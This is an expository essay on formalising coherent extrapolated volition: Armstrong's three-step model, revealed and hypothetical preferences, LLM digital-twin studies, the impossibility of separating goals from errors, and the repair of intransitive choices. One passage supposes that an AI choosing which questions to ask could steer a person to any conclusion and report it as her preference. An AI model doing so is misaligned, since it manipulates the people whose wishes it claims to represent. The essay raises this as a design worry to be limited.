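# Formalising coherent extrapolated volition with revealed preferences, consistency repair and normalised utilities

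## Coherent extrapolated volition and Armstrong's three-step model

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those wishes agree, rather than simply obey orders or follow a list of values written by its programmers. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

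In December 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a short post on the forum LessWrong that reduced coherent extrapolated volition to three steps. The AI predicts what each person would choose, removes the inconsistencies in those choices by asking what the person would say about them, and adds up the results on a common scale. Armstrong (2011) intended the post, *CEV-inspired models*, as a first attempt for others to improve.

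### The proposal of 2004

Yudkowsky proposed CEV as a way to choose the goal of a Friendly AI, his term for an AI that remains good for people after it has become far more intelligent than they are. Keeping that goal fixed while the AI rewrites its own code is a separate problem. He distrusted every direct choice of goal, because programmers who wrote their favourite moral principles into the AI would also write in their mistakes. If he drew up ten inalienable rights himself, he expected to get at least three of them wrong. He therefore looked for a procedure that would return the choice to humanity.

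Yudkowsky explained "volition" with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his volition. A friend who knows where the diamond is and still gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

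The step from the real Fred to a Fred who knows about box B is so small that it is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the AI must work out his volition about what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Some procedure has to take a model of Fred's mind and whatever else the AI knows, and return his volition. Yudkowsky called this procedure the dynamic and admitted that its inner workings were, for the time being, "something complicated".

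"Extrapolated" describes what the dynamic does to Fred. His volition is what he would wish for under four changes, three of which Yudkowsky put as "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The diamond case is an example of knowing more. An example of thinking faster is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. For the third change, Yudkowsky imagined that Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

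The fourth change is that people should have "grown up farther together", so the dynamic has to extrapolate them as they argue with and influence one another, not in isolation. When a reader asked how a machine could do any of this, Yudkowsky answered that it would need a model of each mind detailed enough to approximate the result of actually intervening on the person. The intervention might be to insert the missing knowledge, have the person think for a year, or see what opinions they held after fifty more years of growing up.

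He also named three things that can go wrong. An extrapolation has *spread* when it comes out differently depending on chance or on facts nobody can compute. It has *muddle* when it contradicts itself, as with a man who will not want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. It has *distance* to the degree that the present person would find the result hard to understand. Distance is small in Fred's case, since he would accept the news about box B at once, and greatest for volitions he would find incomprehensible.

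Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to rule something out than to steer people towards a particular future. He counted "humanity does not want anything in this sense" among the possible answers, and held that an AI which gets that answer must not manufacture a different one. In a later remark, quoted in the LessWrong entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on whatever parts of the extrapolated volitions turn out to be coherent, without assuming that any will, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere.

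Yudkowsky regarded CEV as a starting procedure, to be used first to ask humanity what procedure it wants instead. The answer might be quite unlike CEV. He was also unsure of the details. His rules linking the degree of agreement to the AI's licence to act came nearest to a method for combining many people's wishes into one decision. Within two days of writing the essay, however, he had decided that these rules probably did not belong in the core of the proposal, and he left them in the text with a note saying so.

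### Why a bad model would help

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky warned that it described what he wanted, not how to do it. He was more worried that people would enjoy guessing what CEV would decide. On the mailing list that hosted much of the early discussion, he announced that anyone who wanted to argue about CEV's output had to donate to the institute first. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, and $1000 bought the right to argue until the Singularity.

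By late 2011, people were still guessing what CEV would do, with little more detail to go on. A LessWrong post from that October, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, concedes at the start that CEV is "just a sketch". Armstrong wrote his own post after a discussion in which, as he told it with some exaggeration, the participants agreed that CEV might or might not do certain things, possibly, in certain situations. He thought they lacked an explicit model, and that without one, people's claims about CEV reflect how they feel about it. As an example, he said that he disliked the idea and could construct a series of steps by which his own extrapolated volition ended up wanting the death of the universe. He added that this was no more credible than somebody else's assurance that CEV would solve every problem and produce lots of cute puppies.

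Armstrong therefore concludes that "even bad, obviously incomplete models would be good", provided people can work out what the models predict, because they can improve a bad model but not an undefined one. I think this modest argument survives the objection that an ugly result may be the fault of the model and not of CEV. That is true, but with an explicit model a critic can point to the step that produced the result, and a defender can propose a different one.

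Armstrong asked readers to propose their own models. One suggested starting with something much simpler than a human, such as a norn, an artificial creature from a computer game. A norn's drives are explicitly defined, so one could approximate its utility function very accurately. The same reader acknowledged a drawback, which is that a norn cannot look at the result and approve or reject it.

### The notions the model needs

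Armstrong took his terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and mostly assumed readers knew them. A simple example can introduce them. Mara and Joel want to spend Saturday together, and they can go for a hike, visit a museum or see a film.

An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, in as much detail as anyone concerned cares about. In this example, one outcome is that the two of them spend Saturday hiking. A *preference* ranks one outcome above another for one person, as when Mara prefers the hike to the museum. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz describes the common assumption in economics that we can infer her preferences from what she is disposed to choose. On this assumption, she prefers the hike if she would choose it when the museum was also on offer.

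Mara can't control the weather, so she chooses between *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. If she plans to hike but see the film if it rains, she might have a 70% chance of hiking and a 30% chance of seeing the film.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that ranking lotteries by their probability-weighted average matches Mara's own ranking. This average is the lottery's *expected utility*. Suppose the hike gets 10, the museum 6 and the film 0. The plan just described then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than 6, so Mara prefers it to the museum. If the chance of a dry day fell to 50%, the plan's expected utility would be 5 and she would choose the museum.

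The numbers summarise such choices. Yudkowsky made this point in the mailing-list debate about CEV, writing that in the original mathematics "wanting is deduced from deciding, not the other way around". The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary. Adding 20 to each of Mara's numbers, or dividing them all by ten, changes no comparison between lotteries. Joel's numbers are just as arbitrary, so adding hers to his is meaningless until somebody fixes a common scale. A rule that fixes one is called a *normalisation*.

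A *policy* is a complete plan of action. "Look out of the window at eight, hike if it is dry, otherwise see the film" is a policy for Saturday, and with a 70% chance of dry weather, its expected utility for Mara is 7. For an AI with great power over the world, a policy specifies what the AI will do in every situation it might meet, and each policy has some expected utility for each person alive.

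Finally, an outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Mara and Joel can reach the museum by a fast tram or a slow bus they both hate. Going by bus is not Pareto-optimal, since the tram would be better for both. The hike is Pareto-optimal if Mara likes it best, because any other outcome would be worse for her. The film is also Pareto-optimal if it is Joel's favourite. Pareto-optimality therefore excludes wasteful outcomes like the bus, but doesn't determine who should get their way.

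### The model in full

Armstrong kept Yudkowsky's three words as labels, in the order volition, extrapolation, coherence.

Armstrong used revealed preferences as the first ingredient, to represent *volition*. People face only a tiny fraction of the choices that an AI would need to know about, so he extended the idea to hypothetical revealed preferences. The AI calculates what a person would decide in a given situation, even if that situation never arises.

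*Extrapolation* deals with inconsistencies in a person's predicted choices. The choices may be intransitive, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. They may also violate independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion not change the preference between them. The AI then turns to the person's stated meta-preferences, meaning what they say about their own preferences, and calculates how they would resolve the conflict if asked. Many people have never heard of these conditions and would not see why they matter, so the AI would present them with transitive and independent sets of preferences, derived from their own revealed ones, and have them choose one.

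After that, Armstrong wrote, everyone's preferences can be expressed as a utility function, if you are willing to "wave your hands wildly" over some known difficulties. He named three. Some people may value one thing infinitely less than another but not at zero, which would require infinitesimal numbers, such as those in the non-standard reals, a number system he mentioned. Others may have lexicographic preferences, in which a second consideration counts only when the first is tied, as with a parent who would accept no sum of money for the slightest extra risk to a child. And some will refuse to choose. He set these difficulties aside, along with "related issues" that he did not list.

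Under *coherence* the AI normalises the utility function of each existing person and adds the functions together. The sum is the model's CEV. Armstrong and his colleagues in Oxford were still looking for a sensible normalisation. In the meantime he suggested a "cheap and easy" one. It assigns 1 to the expected utility a person would get if the AI did exactly what they wanted, and 0 to the expected utility they would get if the AI worked completely against them. He said it had surprisingly good properties.

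Armstrong called his model simplistic, and it is certainly thin compared with Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what one finds after extrapolating and contrasted it with a person's decision, whereas Armstrong's first step consists of predicted decisions. One commenter remarked that extrapolation should come before volition. Armstrong's second step repairs two kinds of inconsistency but does not estimate what people would want after fifty more years of growing up. Yudkowsky's coherence depended on agreement between people and might produce no result, while Armstrong's sum of utilities yields a ranking however much people disagree.

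### One Saturday through the three steps

Suppose an AI has to plan the day for Mara and Joel, the weather is sure to be dry, and the AI does not yet have any of the numbers above.

It first predicts their choices. Mara would choose the hike over the museum and the museum over the film, but if offered only the film or the hike, she would choose the film. She would find the museum as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the hike and a 40% chance of the film. Joel would put the film first, then the museum, then the hike, and would find the museum as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the film and a 20% chance of the hike.

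Joel's choices are consistent, but Mara's form a cycle, so the AI works out what she would say if it showed her the cycle. She would say that she picked the film over the hike only because she was picturing the climb at the end of a tiring week, and that she wants the hike to rank higher. Her order is now hike, museum, film.

Finally, the AI scores each person's best available plan as 1 and their worst as 0, uses their preferences between gambles to place the museum between the two, and adds up each plan's scores across people.

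| | Hike | Museum | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Joel | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

The museum has the highest total, and the AI books two tickets.

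## Hypothetical revealed preferences

An observer can apply revealed preference without access to Mara's mind or an opinion about what is good for her, because only her choices among available options count. DesRoches (2020), in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, states the usual test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which anyone who has revealed a preference for x over y must not also reveal one for y over x. On this theory, the best option for a person is whichever one they choose. If a diner can afford either cake or fruit and takes the cake, the cake is best for him.

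But Mara has never had to choose between a world without ageing and a world with twice as much wilderness, and a very powerful AI would have to rank such worlds on her behalf. Armstrong's hypothetical choices would let it do so without waiting for her to act.

### From observed choices to predicted ones

Economists already do something similar on a small scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that economists cannot learn from past records how Danes would respond to a low one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated people's preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising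 the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Computer scientists call their version of this method inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts from one and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

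Both methods use preferences to predict new choices, and they assume that people act, at least roughly, to get what they want. Armstrong's AI would instead predict the decision first and then infer the preference, so the prediction need not assume that Mara is rational. It does require some knowledge of how she thinks, because a record of past behaviour may not be enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concerns a similar problem with AI agents. An observer can only partly infer an agent's world model, meaning its internal picture of how things in its environment depend on one another, from its behaviour. When the environment changes, the observer may be able to narrow down what the agent will do but not predict it exactly.

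### How well AI predicts individual people

Armstrong assumed an AI that could predict people's decisions. Several teams have since tested how close language models come to this by having them answer as particular people and comparing the models' answers with those people's own.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer, then filled in surveys and played five economic games with real money at stake, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) different parts of this material, withholding the answers it had to predict, and asked it to respond as the participant would. Two weeks later the participants took the surveys and played the games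 again, which showed how consistently people repeat their own answers.

For the games, the researchers measured the average distance between the predicted and actual choice on a scale from 0 to 1. For attitudes, they took 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
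| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Together, a person's interview and other survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common survey answer and matching the person's own consistency. They did not help in the games. Even with two hours of life story, the model's choices were closer than the participants' real ones to those of someone trying to earn as much as possible. A smaller model trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

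This is awkward for Armstrong's first step, because the games are the part of the study closest to revealed preference. The model predicts what people say about politics, religion and family much better than what they do with money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's values and self-image without showing how these affect behaviour when something is at stake.

Headline figures in this field are often ratios of the model's accuracy to the person's own consistency. The Twin-2K-500 project, for instance, built "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) puts their accuracy at about 0.72, or 0.88 as a ratio. Such ratios look better than they are, because a method can score highly without any knowledge of the individual. In Park and colleagues' study, always giving the most common answer would score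 59.3 / 79.5, or about 0.75.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, and asked each twin the same questions. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the human answered 5 would score 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about the person scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and humans, which measures how well the twins predict who will be above or below average, was only 0.20. With demographic facts alone it was 0.145, so the detailed histories helped somewhat.

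Newer models may do better at telling people apart. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on a person's interview and survey matched that person on 73% of answers and matched a generic simulation on 64%. Simulations based only on demographic details matched the person on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%. But these were attitude questions, many of them on subjects the interview had touched on. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and fuller personal data did not reliably make the twins informative enough to replace human answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires,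 where many models stayed close to typical human scores.

Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling simulated answers among the participants would not change any average. Armstrong's model can tolerate some confusion of this kind because it adds up everyone's utilities. If the AI swapped Mara's and Joel's entire utility functions, the museum would still rank first. The confusion does harm when the AI has to give each person something different, such as a dinner or a medical treatment.

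Better models will presumably improve on these numbers. But the bottom row of the table shows that people changed about one answer in five within two weeks. Even if a model predicted both answers perfectly, we would still not know which one is the preference.

### The wording of the question

The same person can also give different answers on the same day. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain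 option. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would have changed their answer with the wording.

The question "What would Mara choose between A and B?" therefore has an answer only once somebody has settled how to describe A and B, in what order to present them, and when to ask. These details may hardly matter when the choice is about a museum visit. But to describe a future civilisation, the AI has to select a few facts out of billions, and it could often find two accurate descriptions that lead Mara to opposite choices.

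Many behavioural economists respond that what counts is a person's "true" preference, which on one definition is what they would have chosen without such distortions. But it is hard to say which choice is distorted. DesRoches discusses the diner from the cafeteria, who cares about his health but also thinks life should have its small pleasures. He takes the cake at the counter and regrets it later in front of the mirror. Calling fruit his true preference assumes that he reasons better at the mirror than at the counter. DesRoches thinks a lasting commitment to health, which the man approves of on reflection, can justify this assumption, but he does not claim that such a commitment lies behind every choice.

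### Beliefs, desires and mistakes

A person's choice depends on what they believe and what they want. Yudkowsky's Fred chose box A only because he thought the diamond was in it. Even if the AI could predict this choice perfectly, it would be wrong about what Fred wants if it recorded a preference for box A.

Even a choice based on true beliefs can be misleading. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that she values being vaccinated. It does not represent her expectation that the vaccine will prevent flu, so it cannot infer that she values being free of flu. If somebody later invented an equally effective nasal spray, an AI relying on this conclusion would have no reason to offer it to her.

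The same choice can result from different combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers Mara's utility by 2, that getting soaked would lower it by *h*, and that she thinks it will rain with probability *p*. She takes the umbrella if *p* × *h* is more than 2. She will therefore take it if *p* is 0.3 and *h* is 10, and also if *p* is 0.6 and *h* is 5. The product is 3 in both cases, so we cannot tell from her choice which is true.

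Hypothetical choices help here because the AI can predict further ones. For example, it can work out whether Mara would rather win a prize if it rains or if a wheel with a 40% chance of red stops on red. If she would bet on the wheel, she thinks rain is less than 40% likely, which rules out the 0.6. This works so long as she wants the prize equally in any weather and bets sensibly. The AI could also show her the forecast before asking, but it would then no longer be predicting what she would choose as she is now. Proposals to inform or improve people before consulting them are a separate matter.

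The condition that she bets sensibly is harder to meet. People make mistakes, so the usual assumption is that they choose better options more often, but not always. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*U*/*σ*), where *U* is the option's utility and *σ* is the amount of noise. If *σ* = 1 and Mara picks the film over a night hike nine times out of ten on Friday evenings, the odds are 9 to 1, so the film's utility is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2 units.

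That is a reasonable estimate if her errors are random. But perhaps she would love the night hike, and turns it down every Friday because she is tired and wrongly expects to be miserable. The formula would convert this repeated mistake into a strong preference against the hike. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe this failure in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The formula doesn't even require that people make mistakes, since Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that people always choose their best option, for reasons the observer cannot fully see.

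One could instead assume, for example, that people start out making mistakes and improve with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a learner's reward function. It proves guarantees for some methods and settings and shows that in others no guarantee is possible.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

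Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an AI could, without such assumptions, infer from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how that person goes wrong. They imagined an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Hypothetical revealed preferences would provide this knowledge if prediction were perfect.

Their framework models a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If *π* is everything the person would do, then *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer knows *π* and has to find *p* and *R*.

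Suppose Mara goes hiking on dry Saturdays and to the cinema on wet ones. At least four combinations of wants and planner fit this behaviour.

| What Mara wants | How she chooses | How to help her on a wet Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| A hike when it is dry, a film when it is wet | She picks what she wants most | Take her to a film |
| A film when it is dry, a hike when it is wet | She picks what she wants least | Take her hiking |
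| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed rule | It makes no difference |
| A hike in any weather | She picks what she expects to enjoy, but overrates the misery of rain | Take her hiking |

No further observation of Mara can decide between them, since they agree on everything she would ever do. More generally, any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces *π*. The pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved, in work on corrupted rewards, that whatever an AI in this position does, its loss under some candidate reward function is at least half of the greatest loss possible.

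Most people would dismiss the second and third rows of the table as silly. Scientists often reject silly explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that this does not help. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Any pair that fits Mara's behaviour contains all the information about that behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces it. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three rows of the table are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they need only a description of what she does and a few more lines of code, such as "she wants whatever she does, and picks what she wants most".

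The fourth row sounds like real psychology, and it needs extra information about how much Mara dreads the rain and how wrong she is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any sensible account of a human being will contain a lot of this kind of information. In one famous experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify all such quirks. Judgements about what counts as a quirk also differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one individual over time.

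They offer this part only as a conjecture, which they could not prove because "sensible" has no formal definition. A definition that everybody accepted would nearly solve the problem. A further result does not depend on the conjecture, and holds even if the sensible account turns out to be simple. If we reverse everything the person wants in the sensible account, and also reverse the planner so that it aims for the worst instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by at most an instruction to reverse both parts. An AI therefore cannot use simplicity to decide whether to help Mara or to thwart her. This is true for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Designing a language in which the right answer is the shortest program would require already knowing the right answer.

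Armstrong's 2011 model assumes the first row, in which people want what they choose. Its second step corrects choices that contradict one another, but hiking when it is dry and seeing a film when it is wet are consistent choices. If the fourth row is true of Mara, no step of the model will reveal it.

To infer preferences from behaviour, we have to add assumptions that can't themselves be derived from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what it is to act rationally. People evidently share many of them, since we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and we often agree. One such assumption is that people are rational apart from random noise, but this is too strong. A weaker one is that people have certain known biases. Evans and colleagues, for instance, inferred people's preferences together with particular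 flaws, such as short-sighted planning.

One can also look at how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, so the better hand wins the money. Perhaps she wants to win and judges from the cards that Bob probably has less, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his manner that he has more. Either of these opposite goals would lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might be able to tell which goal she has. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they exceed 50%, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%, she wants to flatter Bob. But to read the procedure this way, we would have to know which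 parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is far from easy.

One objection is that we could find out what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but reply that it already relies on many assumptions about people, such as that Alice isn't trying to fail. I see no reason for an AI to do without such assumptions, but somebody has to choose them, because more data will not determine which ones to use.

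### One-step hypotheticals

An AI that predicts answers also chooses the questions, which gives it some power over the result. With enough clever questions in the right order, it could perhaps lead Mara to almost any conclusion and then report that conclusion as her preference. In a later post, *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposed a limit on how far a question may lead a person.

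Armstrong starts from the observation that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea is not thinking about politics or music, but would have opinions on both if a friend asked. He uses *hypothetical* to mean a short event that brings such an opinion to mind, like a question, an email or something on television. The person only has to picture two states of affairs and judge one better than the other, and need not answer aloud. Armstrong represents this judgement by a number whose sign shows which state they prefer and whose size shows how strongly, although he admits that the size is difficult to define.

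The AI estimates what judgement each possible hypothetical would produce within a short period, say a week. To limit how much the AI changes the person, the event must be brief and must be the first intervention in that period, so that the AI cannot use earlier ones to influence the judgement. Armstrong wants a reaction as close as possible to the person's first, unvarnished one.

Within these limits, the question may be new to the person. He gives the example of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe. Few people have a ready opinion on this, so he calls it a one-step hypothetical, and familiar questions zero-step. He describes the one-step hypothetical as "the very first tentative step of CEV", since it shows what people would think about a new problem without first making them cleverer.

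A reader named Avturchin asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice. He could imagine giving a random answer about the Neanderthals, then sticking to it and finding reasons for it to remain consistent.

Armstrong replied that it would be a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, more than answers to familiar questions do. But he did not expect them to be completely random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would itself be informative. He said the worry about finding reasons later did not apply, because the AI would not actually ask all these questions.

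The last point is correct, since nobody becomes attached to an answer they never gave, but it addresses only half of Avturchin's worry. The other half is that the opinion may not exist until the question produces it, and this applies to predicted answers as much as to real ones. The appeal to patterns is more promising. If Mara would grant the Neanderthals rights under 95 of 100 fair phrasings, it seems reasonable to say that she favours those rights, even if she has never thought about them. If she would do so under only 52, the AI has learned mainly that she has no settled view. Someone still has to decide which phrasings are fair and how many must agree.

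Another reader doubted that people have preferences in the required sense. He might judge an apple better than an orange today, and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong saw this as a preference that depends on circumstances and can be written down that way. The reader accepted that this removes many apparent contradictions, but he still suspected that "preference" is only a name we give to patterns in what people do, and that nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

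## Non-transitive and non-independent preferences, and repairing them by algorithm

Some contradictions remain even after the AI has taken a person's circumstances into account. Armstrong would have it resolve them by working out what the person would say. It would be simpler to apply a fixed rule that needs only the person's choices, but there are several such rules, and they can give different answers for the same person.

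### Cycles and gaps

Transitivity requires that if Mara finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. Her predicted choices for Saturday violate this requirement. She prefers the hike to the museum, the museum to the film and the film to the hike, so whichever she gets, she would prefer one of the others.

Sensible rules for choosing can produce cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone with a sweet tooth who is trying to eat less sugar. She can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump and with two, or between two and three, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, describes someone who ranks three universities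 A, B, C on research, B, C, A on teaching, and C, A, B on public impact. If they prefer whichever of two universities wins on most criteria, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

People may also be unable to compare two options, which is different from being indifferent. If Mara is indifferent between an apple and an orange, adding a penny to the apple should make her choose it. If she cannot compare them, she may still be unable to after the penny is added. A person's preferences are *complete* if they can compare every pair of options.

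### Independence and the Allais choices

Independence is a condition on preferences between lotteries. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be lotteries and *λ* a probability greater than 0. The mixture *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*r* gives Mara *p* with probability *λ* and *r* otherwise. If she finds *p* at least as good as *q*, independence requires her to find *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*r* at least as good as *λq* + (1 − *λ*)*r*. For example, suppose she prefers the hike to the museum, but will toss a coin and see the film if it lands heads. She should still choose the hike for tails, because the film is equally likely whatever she chooses.

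In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between R1 and R2, and then between R3 and R4.

| | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| R2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| R3 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| R4 | 0% | 11% | 89% |

Most chose R1 and R3. No utility function *u* fits both choices. If R1 is better than R2, then

*u*(1m) > 0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.89 *u*(1m) + 0.01 *u*(0),

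and subtracting 0.89 *u*(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*(1m) > 0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.01 *u*(0).

If R3 is better than R4, then

0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1m) + 0.89 *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1m).

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers *u* assigns.

Splitting each option into an 89% part and an 11% part shows where independence fails. In the 89% part, R1 and R2 both give a million, and R3 and R4 both give nothing. In the 11% part, both pairs offer the same choice, between a certain million and a 10 in 11 chance of five million. Under independence, the 89% part should not affect the choice, but most people reverse their choice when it changes from a million to nothing.

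One can defend these people by describing the outcomes in more detail. Someone who picks R2 and gets nothing has turned down a guaranteed million, and may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from R3. Suppose five million has a utility of 12, one million 10, ordinary nothing 0, and nothing after turning down a guaranteed million −20. R1 then has an expected utility of 10, against 9.9 for R2, and R3 has 1.2, against 1.1 for R4, so both choices maximise expected utility.

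Gustafsson objects that if we may always split outcomes in this way, no choice can count as inconsistent. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This restriction seems reasonable, but it means an AI has to judge which regrets are rational before it can tell whether Mara's preferences need repair.

### Testing a finite set of choices

Economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference to find contradictions in a long list of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this and similar tests to evaluate and train language models. Let *x*ₜ be the bundle of goods someone buys at prices *p*ₜ. If another bundle *x*ₛ would have cost no more at those prices, the purchase reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ. Purchases can also reveal a preference through a chain. If they reveal a preference for one bundle over a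 second, and for the second over a third, they reveal a preference for the first over the third. The axiom requires that whenever purchases reveal a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ, directly or through a chain, *x*ₜ was not cheaper than *x*ₛ at the prices *p*ₛ. If it was cheaper, the person who bought *x*ₛ could have spent less on a bundle they like at least as much.

Suppose one week a coffee costs 2 and a tea costs 1, and Joel buys four coffees and one tea for 9. The next week the prices are swapped, and he buys one coffee and four teas, again for 9. Each week he could have bought the other week's drinks for 6, so his purchases reveal a preference for each bundle over the other, which violates the axiom.

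Afriat's theorem states that a record of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function explains it, in the sense that the person always bought the best bundle they could afford. In that case there is a continuous, concave function that never falls when the person gets more of a good. To check, one looks for a number *u*ₜ and a positive number *λ*ₜ for each purchase such that

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ)

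for every pair of purchases. These are linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Many different utility functions may fit the same record.

Afriat also proposed measuring how badly a record fails by shrinking the person's budgets until the contradictions disappear. Joel's disappear when his budgets fall below two thirds of what he spent, so he scores 0.67, where 1 is consistent. Another measure is the money a trader could make from him. A trader able to deal at both weeks' prices could buy each bundle for 6 and sell it to him for 9.

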